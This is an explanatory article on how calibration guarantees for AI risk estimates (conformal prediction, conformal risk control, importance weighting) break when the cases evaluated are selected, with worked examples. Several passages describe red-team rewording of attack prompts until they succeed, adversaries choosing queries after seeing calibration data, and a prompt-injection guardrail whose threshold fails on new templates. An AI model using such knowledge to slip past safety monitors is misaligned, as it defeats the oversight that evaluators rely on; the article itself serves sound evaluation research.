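# Calibrating AI risk estimates when the cases that matter are selected, not sampled

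## What a calibration guarantee promises and what it assumes

Developers and auditors estimate an AI system's risk by running it on cases whose outcomes people have checked, counting the failures or grading their severity, and then making a claim about cases that nobody has checked yet. The checked cases form the calibration set, which is used after training to set a threshold or estimate a failure rate. Some methods for getting from the checked cases to the unchecked ones carry mathematical guarantees that hold for any model, however opaque, and for calibration sets of ordinary size. These guarantees all depend on an assumption about where the cases come from.

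A typical claim is that a model fails on at most 5% of requests. This means little until someone specifies whether those are the requests users sent last month, the ones they will send next month, or the prompts in a public benchmark. A calibration guarantee covers a new request if it can be treated as a random draw from a pool containing both it and the calibration requests. The requests people worry about often don't fit this description. Someone may ask a company to delete particular records, a red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave) may keep only the prompts that caused failures, or a hazard may be so rare that a random sample contains no instance of it. Whether a calibrated number still holds for such cases depends on what was originally claimed.

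### Four meanings of "calibrated"

In its simplest sense, a calibration guarantee is an estimated failure rate. If 30 of 1,000 calibration requests fail, the estimate is 3%, and a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which accounts for sampling error, is near 4%.

A second meaning of calibration concerns predicted probabilities. A model might route a customer's message to "billing" with a stated confidence of 0.97. Its confidence is calibrated if 97% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.97 are right, and likewise at every other level. Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that this is a property of groups of answers. It does not guarantee that any particular message was routed correctly.

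Calibration can also mean coverage. The method outputs a set of possible outcomes, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. Finally, a method can bound an expected loss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as a loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. The probability of a coverage failure is a special case of this risk, where the loss is 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise.

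A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model whose confidence matches frequencies perfectly can still fail often, and a prediction set can have exact coverage even when the model behind it is nearly useless. Coverage is the best example of how the guarantees work because its proof is short enough to show where the assumption enters.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

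Conformal prediction goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, uses separate data to train the model and to calibrate it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the full theory.

Suppose a monitor reads another model's replies and predicts how harmful human raters will find each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The operator wants an upper limit on the raters' grade that holds for 95% of replies, so the tolerated error rate α is 0.05.

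1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. In this example it is the raters' grade minus the monitor's predicted grade. The choice has to be final before anyone looks at the calibration set.
2. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, meaning (n+1)(1−α) rounded up to a whole number.
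4. For a new reply, output every grade whose score would be at or below the threshold. This is the prediction set.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. Barring ties, 49 calibration scores lie above it. If the threshold is 12, a reply with a predicted grade of 20 gets a prediction set from 0 to 32.

### The proof by ranks

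The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new reply. Sₙ₊₁ is still unknown because the raters have not graded the reply. The prediction set contains the true grade exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold.

Now imagine all n+1 scores in one sorted list, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when it holds one of the ranks 1 to k in this longer list. (At rank k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie beneath it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it. At rank k+1 or higher, at least k of them lie beneath it.)

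Exactly one of the n+1 cases holds any given rank. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes, then each case has the same chance of holding that rank, and the chance must be 1/(n+1). Adding up the k favourable ranks gives

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ threshold) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the example, this is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. The 950th score would have given 950/1,001, or about 94.9%, which falls short of 95%, so the formula uses n+1 instead of n. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

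The argument uses exchangeability only once, for the claim that every case has the same chance of holding a given rank, and the rest is counting. The monitor doesn't have to be accurate, and the scores don't have to follow a familiar distribution. If the monitor is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold will be large and the prediction sets too wide to be useful.

The guarantee also requires that the monitor was not trained on the calibration replies. The scores are exchangeable because the cases are exchangeable and the same fixed formula scores every case. If the monitor had trained on the calibration replies, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its error on a new reply. The new score would then rank high too often, and coverage would fall below the guaranteed level.

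### How much exchangeability asks for

The more familiar assumption in statistics is that cases are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). This is stronger than exchangeability, which allows cases to depend on each other. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because if the first card is the ace of spades, the second cannot be. The same is true of requests drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log.

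Requests drawn from a mixture can also be exchangeable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether all n+1 requests are drawn independently from a quiet week or from a week of heavy attacks. Seeing one attack makes the next more likely, so the requests are dependent, but they are still exchangeable and the guarantee holds. It would not hold if the calibration requests came from the quiet week and the new request came from the week of heavy attacks.

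As that last case shows, exchangeable cases must all follow the same distribution. The calibration cases come from the source distribution, P, and the cases the risk claim is about come from the target distribution, Q. The ordinary guarantee therefore requires Q to equal P. P and Q must match in their proportions as well as in the topics they cover, since a group of hard requests that is twice as common under Q as under P shifts the ranks.

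### What the average leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases and over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Performance can therefore fall well short of the guaranteed level for some kinds of cases or with some calibration sets.

An operator draws only one calibration set, and the true coverage it produces may be above or below 95%. For i.i.d. cases and scores without ties, the theory in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives the exact distribution of that coverage. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, it is Beta(951, 50), which has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Under this distribution, a little under half of calibration sets produce coverage below 95%. With n = 100, the standard deviation is about 2 points. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies a related method to language models that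 may decline to answer, notes that a failure rate measured on test data can therefore exceed α without contradicting the guarantee.

The average over cases matters more for safety, because with an overall error rate of 5%, a kind of request that makes up 2% of traffic could fail every time. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls, the commands a language model sends to outside software. The fields of a call play different roles, and if one role accounts for a share p of the fields, controlling the overall risk at α limits the risk in that role only to α/p. An overall limit of 5% therefore allows a risk of up to 50% in a role with a tenth of the fields.

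Operators can guarantee coverage within groups that they name in advance by computing a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, must return intervals of infinite expected length. Without further assumptions, operators therefore can't get a useful guarantee for an individual request and must choose which groups to average over.

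### The smallest error rate a calibration set can certify

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k cannot exceed n, which requires α ≥ 1/(n+1). With a thousand calibration cases, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is about 0.1%. Guaranteeing one failure in a million requires at least 999,999 cases.

The reason is that, with probability 1/(n+1), the new score is larger than every calibration score, so none of them can serve as its upper limit. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by adding a score of infinity to the calibration list in place of the unknown new score. If α is too small, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the guarantee is still true but uninformative.

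The limit applies to each group separately when groups have their own thresholds. A group with 15 calibration cases can get no lower than 1/16, or 6.25%, whatever the size of the whole calibration set. A better model does not change this limit, because it depends only on the number of calibration cases in the group.

### From coverage to losses

Many failures come in sizes. A program that outlines tumours in medical images can miss 2% of a tumour or 80% of it, and a yes-or-no notion of coverage treats both as misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument to such losses. The system has a setting λ, and raising λ makes it more cautious. The loss must never rise as λ rises, and it must have a known maximum B. Writing R(λ) for the average loss on the calibration set, the method picks the smallest λ for which

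(n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The second term assigns the unseen case the worst possible loss. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the unseen case is then at most α. For n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and B = 1, the average calibration loss may be at most 0.04905. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, that limit allows 49 misses in 1,000. Split conformal prediction is a special case, since its threshold, the 951st score, also leaves 49 scores above it.

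Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it cannot test the assumption that calibration and test images are exchangeable, because the random splits made them so. The guarantee also depends on the loss never rising as λ increases. Otherwise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

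Conformal risk control's guarantee still averages over calibration sets. Someone who has to sign off on a particular system may want a guarantee for the calibration set they have, which *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides. For each candidate setting λ, the method tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above α. The calibration data yield a p-value, which is small when results this good would be unlikely for a system that risky. The tester either corrects for testing many settings or tests them in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first one that fails. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, every setting that passes has a true risk of at most α. The loss may rise and fall with λ, but the calibration cases must be i.i.d., since exchangeability alone does not ensure that one calibration set is representative.

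The stronger statement takes more data to support. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, an exact binomial test of a single setting passes only with 40 or fewer failures, while the average guarantee allows 49. Brom and Weigang compared rules for deciding which answers a model may give on its own at a target accuracy. Choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy alone, with no margin, missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations with exchangeable data, while Learn then Test met it in all 190.

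### The assumption in recent work on language models

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks a system the same question several times, say ten, and ranks the distinct answers by how often they appear. The nonconformity score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. Split conformal prediction then determines how many of the top answers a set must include. The method needs only the system's answers, not access to its internals. The paper explicitly states its only distributional assumption, which is that calibration and test items are exchangeable. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, supplied 82 calibration items, so α could not be set below 1/83, or about 1.2%, and an error rate of 1% was unattainable.

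Mouzouni notes that random subsampling from any fixed dataset satisfies the exchangeability assumption, however the dataset was built. That is correct, but it is also the weak point of many benchmark results, because the subsampling makes the calibration items exchangeable only with other items in the same benchmark. The method gives GPT-4.1 a reliability level of 94.6% on a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and that figure applies to further questions from the same benchmark. Applying it to the questions children actually ask requires a second assumption, which random subsampling does not support. Mouzouni lists three ways exchangeability can fail: hand-picked difficult items, an agent that changes after calibration, and queries that an adversary chooses after seeing the calibration set, which the paper's threat model excludes.

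*CARE* (2026), a system for summarising medical documents, uses conformal risk control to limit invented content and Learn then Test to limit omissions. For convenience, its main text assumes that documents are i.i.d. across calibration and use, which is sufficient for both methods, although conformal risk control needs only exchangeability. A hospital that relies on either assumption is assuming that next year's patients will resemble the calibration patients.

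Such a claim can be false without causing any error in the calculation. Brom and Weigang calibrated a threshold in English for a promised accuracy of 95% and then applied it in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region), where it reached that accuracy in 8. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a failure that an operator could notice before any labels arrived. After calibration on one dataset and testing on another, 96% to 100% of the prediction sets were empty in all 12 combinations. A shift less severe than that one can lower coverage without changing the usual size of the sets, and then only fresh labels from the target distribution will reveal the drop.

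## How selecting the cases breaks the guarantee

Next year's patients may differ from this year's without anyone planning it. Selection can make the target differ from the source much more abruptly, even if the model and the logged requests stay the same. The size of the effect is easiest to see in a small made-up example, whose numbers later sections reuse.

### A running example

A company draws 1,000 requests at random from its assistant's log and asks people to check the replies. They sort the requests into three groups: ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas; sensitive requests, on subjects such as medicine or self-harm; and attack-like requests, which resemble attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Outside reviewers then choose the requests that worry them, most of which are attack-like, and ask how often the model fails on those.

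| Group | Calibration requests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of source P | Share of target Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 9 | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Sensitive | 90 | 9 | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Attack-like | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1% | 60% |

The model fails on 23 of the 1,000 requests, or 2.3%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.2%. On the reviewers' requests the failure rate is

0.10 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.60 × 50% = 33.1%,

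which is more than 14 times as high. (The example treats the observed rate in each group as the true one, and assumes that the reviewers choose at random within each group.) A larger random sample would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 2.3%.

Conformal thresholds go wrong in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two groups, one of which tends to have low nonconformity scores. If that group is more common in the calibration set than in the target, the threshold comes out too low and the prediction sets leave out the true value too often.

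### How badly a group can do under a valid guarantee

The company in the example could truthfully promise a failure rate of at most 5% on random requests. How much does that promise limit failures within one group? Let α be the guaranteed overall rate and s the group's share of the source. Failures inside the group are some of all failures, so

α ≥ P(failure) ≥ P(failure and in the group) = s × P(failure | in the group).

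Dividing by s, and remembering that no rate can exceed 100%, gives

P(failure | in the group) ≤ min(1, α/s).

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove the equivalent statement for prediction sets in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The bound is tight when all the failures fall in one group. Vovk (2012) gives an example in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* of a predictor that is valid at a 5% error level but errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. If men are half the population, then α = 5% and s = 0.5, so the error rate for men is exactly α/s.

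For the attack-like requests, s is 1% and α/s is 5, so the bound doesn't restrict their failure rate. All of them could fail, and that would use only one of the five percentage points the guarantee allows. Up to 55.6% of the sensitive requests could fail, and up to 5.6% of the ordinary ones.

These limits can't all be reached at once, because failures across all the groups can total at most 5% of requests. In the worst case for the reviewers, every attack-like request fails, which uses one percentage point, and the other four points all fall on sensitive requests, 44.4% of which then fail. The reviewers would see a failure rate of 0.60 × 100% + 0.30 × 44.4%, or 73.3%. A correct 5% guarantee on random requests is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to 73.3% on the selected ones.

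The bound also suggests a crude remedy. An operator who wants at most 5% failures in every group that makes up at least 1% of traffic can guarantee an overall failure rate of at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. A conformal guarantee at that level needs at least 1,999 calibration cases, and even with enough cases the prediction sets will usually be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that protects every possible group above a given share of traffic will produce prediction sets that are essentially no narrower on average. Protecting every possible group is very demanding because the groups include arbitrary collections of requests with nothing in common.

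Guaranteeing an error rate for a few groups named beforehand is much easier, because the company can set a separate threshold for each group. But it has only 10 attack-like calibration requests, so the lowest error rate it can guarantee for that group is 1/11, or about 9.1%. It would need at least 19 such requests to guarantee 5%.

### Why calibrating for every single input is no way out

If a method had at least 95% coverage at every input, selecting cases by their inputs would not break the guarantee. Coverage on any mixture of inputs the reviewers chose would be an average of numbers that were all at least 95%. The guarantee would therefore hold under any covariate shift, even if nobody knew the target distribution.

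The impossibility result from the previous section rules this out when inputs vary continuously. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved it for numerical outcomes, and Vovk extended it to classification. The short proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues works by planting a case that the calibration set will almost certainly miss:

1. Take an input x that has probability zero under P, as any single point does when inputs are continuous, and pick any outcome y.
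2. Define a second distribution P′ that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P.
3. Under P′, the input x always comes with the outcome y. A method with coverage at every input must therefore include y in its prediction set at x with probability at least 1−α.
4. The chance that n calibration cases from P′ include the planted pair is at most nε. Otherwise they are ordinary draws from P, and the method has nothing to tell it that the pair exists.
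5. So when the calibration cases really do come from P, the method must still include y at x with probability at least 1−α−nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 1−α.

The argument applies to every outcome y, because y was arbitrary. Suppose the harm monitor from the previous section predicts a whole-number grade from 0 to 100. At α = 0.05, each of the 101 grades must appear in the prediction set with probability at least 95%, so the set will contain about 96 grades on average, whatever the reply was. A method that ignored the reply and output all 101 grades 95% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

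No method can give wide sets only for badly behaved distributions and narrow ones for the rest, because the proof applies to any distribution P with continuous inputs, including a very smooth one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility differently, by restating coverage at every input as ordinary average coverage over a wider family of distributions.

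Requests to a language model are strings of text, not continuous values, so the same request can occur twice. Vovk points out that the theorem does not cover an input with positive probability, because an operator can calibrate on copies of that input alone. At α = 0.05, this takes at least 19 labelled copies of the request. That may be feasible for a short request like "hello", but long prompts rarely repeat.

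The other way around this problem is to assume something about the distribution. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes vary smoothly enough with the input, coverage at each input can approach the desired level as the sample grows. This assumption seems doubtful for attack prompts, where adding a few words may turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

### When predicted probabilities survive selection

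Some monitors output a probability of failure instead of a prediction set. Whether these probabilities stay calibrated after selection depends on whether they were right given the input or only on average.

Suppose one monitor gives every request in the example a 2.3% chance of failure. It is perfectly calibrated on random requests, because 2.3% of them fail. The monitor still gives the requests that reviewers select a 2.3% chance, but 33.1% of them fail. Another monitor gives ordinary requests 1%, sensitive requests 10% and attack-like requests 50%. Each number matches the failure rate in its group, so the scores stay calibrated however the reviewers mix the groups.

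A more realistic monitor might recognise ordinary requests but be unable to tell sensitive requests from attack-like ones. It would score ordinary requests at 1% and the rest at 14%, because 14 of the other 100 calibration requests failed. This monitor is also calibrated on random requests. But two thirds of the reviewers' non-ordinary requests are attack-like, so 36.7% of the requests scored at 14% fail. An operator who looked only at a calibration plot from random traffic would see no difference between the three monitors, because all their points would lie exactly on the diagonal.

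Probabilities stay calibrated under covariate shift if they equal the true chance of failure at every input. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that a classifier that learned the true relationship between inputs and outcomes would be calibrated on both the source and target distributions. In practice, nobody can verify that a monitor has learned this relationship.

Multicalibration is a compromise. It requires predictions to be right on average within each of many groups, which may overlap, or more generally after weighting by each function in a chosen class. To see why this helps, write f(x) for the predicted probability, let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let w(x) be the ratio of an input's probability under Q to its probability under P. Then

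E_P[w(X)(Y − f(X))] = E_Q[Y − f(X)].

The left side is a weighted average error on the source, and the right side is the plain average error on the target. If w belongs to the class of functions used for multicalibration, the left side is close to zero, so the average error under Q is too. For the monitor that always outputs 2.3%, both sides equal 30.8 percentage points.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) reviews earlier proofs that multicalibrated predictors stay calibrated, and even multicalibrated, on a shifted target if the class is rich enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites two studies in which such predictors performed as well as standard reweighting estimators, and often better. A similar condition works for prediction sets, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes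 it as a feasible partial workaround for the impossibility result.

This is attractive because nobody has to know the target at calibration time. But someone still has to choose a class broad enough to contain the selection that later happens, and a broader class takes more data to satisfy. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls covariate shift "hopeless" when w is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved, and says no distribution-free guarantee is possible in that case.

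### What the selection depends on

So far the reviewers have chosen requests by group and otherwise at random, which is selection on recorded features. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) gives the standard definition, in which the chance of selection may depend on the features x but, given x, not on the outcome y. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name because the selection can be extremely lopsided. Even then, attack-like requests fail at the same rate whether or not the reviewers pick them.

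Selection on recorded features is therefore covariate shift, and it can substantially reduce coverage. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues on aerofoil noise, an artificial shift of this kind lowered the coverage of nominal 90% intervals to 82.2%. Coverage can in principle be restored if every kind of case in the target can also occur in the calibration set. An analyst can keep the failure rate for each group and change only the groups' proportions, as in the 33.1% calculation.

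The repair fails when selection depends on unrecorded features. Suppose 80 of the 90 sensitive requests are in English and account for 4 of the 9 failures in the table, while the other 10 are in languages the model handles badly and account for the remaining 5. If the log doesn't record language and the reviewers pick only non-English requests, the sensitive requests they pick will fail 50% of the time, but the analyst will still use 10%. Recording the language would make this selection on recorded features again, so the distinction depends on both what the company chose to log and how the reviewers picked requests.

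Selecting cases by their outcome causes the same problem more directly. If a red team keeps only the prompts that caused failures, its collection will have a 100% failure rate no matter how often such prompts fail. Milder versions are common. For example, if half of attack-like requests fail and users report failed replies five times as often as good ones, about 83% of the reported attack-like requests will be failures. In medicine, *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) gives the example of patients who never enter the study population because they drop out of contact or die before anyone records their outcome.

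Selection on the outcome can be corrected if nothing else affects selection and the analyst knows how strong the effect is. Dividing out the factor of five then recovers the original rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a corresponding coverage guarantee for prediction sets, using weights that depend on the outcome instead of the input. When selection depends on both the outcome and the features in some unknown way, the analyst usually can't determine the right correction from the recorded data.

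Finally, people may select cases in reaction to the model or to the calibration data. Suppose a tester rewords an attack-like request until it works, then submits only that wording. If each wording independently has a 50% chance of working, at least one of ten will work 99.9% of the time. For a sensitive request, where each wording has a 10% chance, at least one of ten will work 65% of the time.

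This resembles keeping only the failures, except that Q is also no longer fixed. If the company patches those failures and recalibrates, the tester can start again on the patched model and will find different requests. Someone who sees the calibration set can also look for requests unlike anything in it, and the new request then depends on the calibration cases it is supposed to be exchangeable with. A weight that was correct before the tester reacted may be wrong afterwards.

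### Which side of the comparison is selected

In the running example, the calibration set is random and the target is selected. A company faces this situation when it has measured ordinary traffic but must answer a question about attacks, deletion requests or a vulnerable group of users. The calibration set contains only 10 attack-like requests, but they determine 30 of the 33.1 percentage points in the estimate. With 5 failures in 10, an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on such requests runs from about 19% to 81%. The estimate would therefore be very uncertain even if the target proportions were known perfectly.

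The opposite situation arises when the calibration set is selected and the target is ordinary use. Suppose the company has 1,000 test prompts from a red team, of which 100 are ordinary, 300 sensitive and 600 attack-like. At the same group failure rates, it would count 331 failures and report 33.1%, when the rate in ordinary use is 2.3%. The company would also have a poor estimate for ordinary requests, which make up 90% of real traffic, because only one failure is expected among the 100 it tested. If the red team had thrown out the ordinary requests as uninteresting, reweighting could not recover their failure rate.

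Overstating risk also causes problems. A filter whose threshold comes from red-team prompts may block far more ordinary requests than it needs to, and a release decision based on 33.1% would rest on a figure that doesn't describe the product being released. A selected calibration set can also understate risk. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates both possibilities. In one scenario, the cases most likely to have labels are those close to the classifier's decision boundary, where prediction is hardest. In another, they are the cases furthest from the boundary, and an evaluation on those will tend to overstate the classifier's performance. Many benchmarks could err in either direction, since their makers may have removed ambiguous questions, which makes the test easier, or questions that existing models already answer, which makes it harder.

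### A threshold that did not transfer

Measured examples of a calibrated threshold failing on new cases are easier to find than clean measurements of selection by people. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated a language model on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and tested it on another. For several pairs of subjects, the error rate was well above the promised limit. They explain that a model good at health questions and bad at mathematics will have lower nonconformity scores on health, so a threshold set on health questions is too low for mathematics.

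Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, reports a more detailed case involving DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has retrieved and raises an alert if the two are too similar, since copied text may mean that a malicious instruction is spreading from one message to the next. Legitimate replies also copy text, for instance when a user asks for a quotation, so the similarity threshold has to be high enough not to flag them.

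For each of two models, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. Both sets covered the same four tasks in equal numbers: acknowledging a message, quoting a record, paraphrasing one and reusing a template. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three false alerts among the 192 calibration replies, or less than 2%. Neither model's calibration replies triggered any, but the test replies triggered 15 for GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

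No calibration reply raised an alert, so every test reply that did must have scored higher than all 192 calibration replies. If the replies were exchangeable, each test reply would have at most a 1 in 193 chance of scoring that high, by the rank argument, and the expected number of alerts would be below one.

That comparison is too strict, however, because each set used 24 request templates with eight records apiece, and replies to the same template are likely to resemble each other. If the 48 templates had been split at random between calibration and testing, a given test template would have at most a 1 in 25 chance of containing a score above every calibration score, so the expected number of alerts could be as high as 192/25, or about 8. Since alerts would tend to occur several at a time, 15 is not far outside what chance could produce. Sol's 69 alerts are much harder to explain by chance.

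The test set used only new request templates, which were not chosen at random, and its source records were in different formats. Xiao notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. In an earlier evaluation, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts in testing, although that evaluation also built its legitimate tasks differently. So the experiment measured the effect of changing the task templates and record formats. Nobody had picked the test requests because they were dangerous or likely to fool the guardrail. The broad tasks and their proportions were the same in the calibration and test sets, so an analyst who had recorded only the task type would have found nothing to reweight.

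## Importance weighting

If the recorded features capture how the target differs from the source, an analyst can correct a failure rate by counting each calibration case in proportion to its importance weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Here Q(x) is the probability of input x under the target, and P(x) is its probability under the source. A request that is four times as common in the target as in the source counts as four requests, and one that is a tenth as common counts as a tenth of a request.

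### The identity

Let L be the loss on a case, either 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or a grade of severity. Let r(x) be the expected loss on input x. If the inputs come from a finite list, then

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(x) r(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · r(x) = E_P[w(X) · L].

The left side is the target risk, which nobody has measured, and the right side is an average over the source, where the company has labels. With continuous inputs, the sums become integrals.

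This derivation needs two conditions. First, r(x), the chance of failure given the recorded input, must be the same under P and Q, because the derivation uses one r(x) for both. Second, P(x) must be above zero wherever Q(x) is, because the derivation divides by P(x). This second condition, called overlap, means that every kind of case found in the target can also occur in the source.

With n calibration cases, the plain estimator is (1/n) Σ wᵢLᵢ and the self-normalised estimator is Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The plain estimator is correct on average if the weights are exact, but it can exceed 100%. The self-normalised estimator has a small bias that vanishes as n grows, but it always stays within the range of the losses. It also works with weights known only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

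In the running example, the weights are 0.10/0.90, 0.30/0.09 and 0.60/0.01:

| Group | Weight | Cases | Total weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.111 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Sensitive | 3.33 | 90 | 300 | 9 | 30 |
| Attack-like | 60 | 10 | 600 | 5 | 300 |
| All | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 331 |

Both estimators raise the estimate from 2.3% to 33.1%. They agree because the calibration set happens to contain exactly the expected number of attack-like requests. About 13% of random draws would contain 14 or more such requests. With 14 attack-like requests, 7 of them failures, and four fewer ordinary ones, the plain estimate would be 45.1% and the self-normalised one 36.4%. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* reports that another approach, adaptive normalisation, improved estimates of a mean in simulations.

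Survey statisticians were using such weights long before machine learning. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) proposed estimating a population total by dividing each sampled value by the probability that its unit entered the sample. A sampled household that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 households. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out that the estimated mean is the ordinary sample mean if every unit has the same chance. When the calibration set is drawn from the target population with unequal probabilities, the importance weight is proportional to the inverse of the selection probability.

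In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied importance weights to fitting models under covariate shift. In that setting, the weights matter only if the model's form is too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. When estimating a failure rate, however, the weights matter unless the system fails equally often on all cases, because the average depends on the mix of cases.

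### How much information is left

The weighted estimate rests on much less information than 1,000 equally weighted cases would provide. A common rule of thumb is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 1,000,000/37,011, or about 27. The ten attack-like requests supply 60% of the total weight and 97% of the sum of squared weights.

The unweighted estimate of 2.3% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The self-normalised estimate of 33.1% has a standard error of about 10 points, close to the 9 or so that 27 labelled requests drawn from the target itself would give. The match is only approximate because the effective sample size depends on the weights and not on the losses. The company would need to label about 25,000 requests to reduce the standard error of the self-normalised estimate to 2 points by random sampling alone.

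Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule in their aerofoil experiment by comparing two methods. One was weighted and used the whole calibration set. The other was unweighted, ran on unshifted data, and used only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size. Coverage varied from trial to trial by almost the same amount in both.

### When a condition fails

An analyst cannot tell from the inputs alone whether the chance of failure for a given input has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Importance weighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the customer population changed. It was much less accurate when a faulty database join altered the recorded activity of customers who were behaving as before. Optimal transport, which moves the recorded values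 towards those in the target data and keeps the old labels, did well after the faulty join but badly after a real change in behaviour. An analyst who sees activity drop therefore has to find out why before choosing a correction.

With text, the recorded features usually summarize the prompt and may omit something that affects failure. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the resulting bias cannot be computed directly without knowing which variables are missing. It instead derives bounds on a model's performance by assuming how strong the omitted variables are.

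A failure of overlap can be easier to spot. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers' requests contain images, and the assistant did not accept images when the company recorded its log. When overlap holds, the true weights average 1 over the source. Here they would average 0.8, which should alert the analyst. Self-normalising hides this because it rescales the weights to average 1, so the failure rate for the other four fifths is reported as the rate for the whole target. If that rate is 33.1%, the true rate for the whole target could be anything from 26.5% to 46.5%.

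*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that missing overlap and concentrated weights are also problems when testers weight a model's outputs instead of its inputs.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

A survey designer sets the selection probabilities and so knows them. A company rarely knows how likely its reviewers were to pick a given request, but it can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the usual method:

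1. Mark each source input 0 and each target input 1.
2. Train a classifier to estimate p(x), the probability that input x is from the target.
3. Use the odds, p(x)/(1−p(x)), as the weight.

By Bayes' rule, the true odds that an input x comes from the target equal w(x) times the ratio of target inputs to source inputs. Self-normalising the weights removes this ratio. In the running example, with 1,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, 10 attack-like requests come from the source and 600 from the target. The probability that an attack-like request comes from the target is therefore 600/610, or 98.4%, and the odds are 60.

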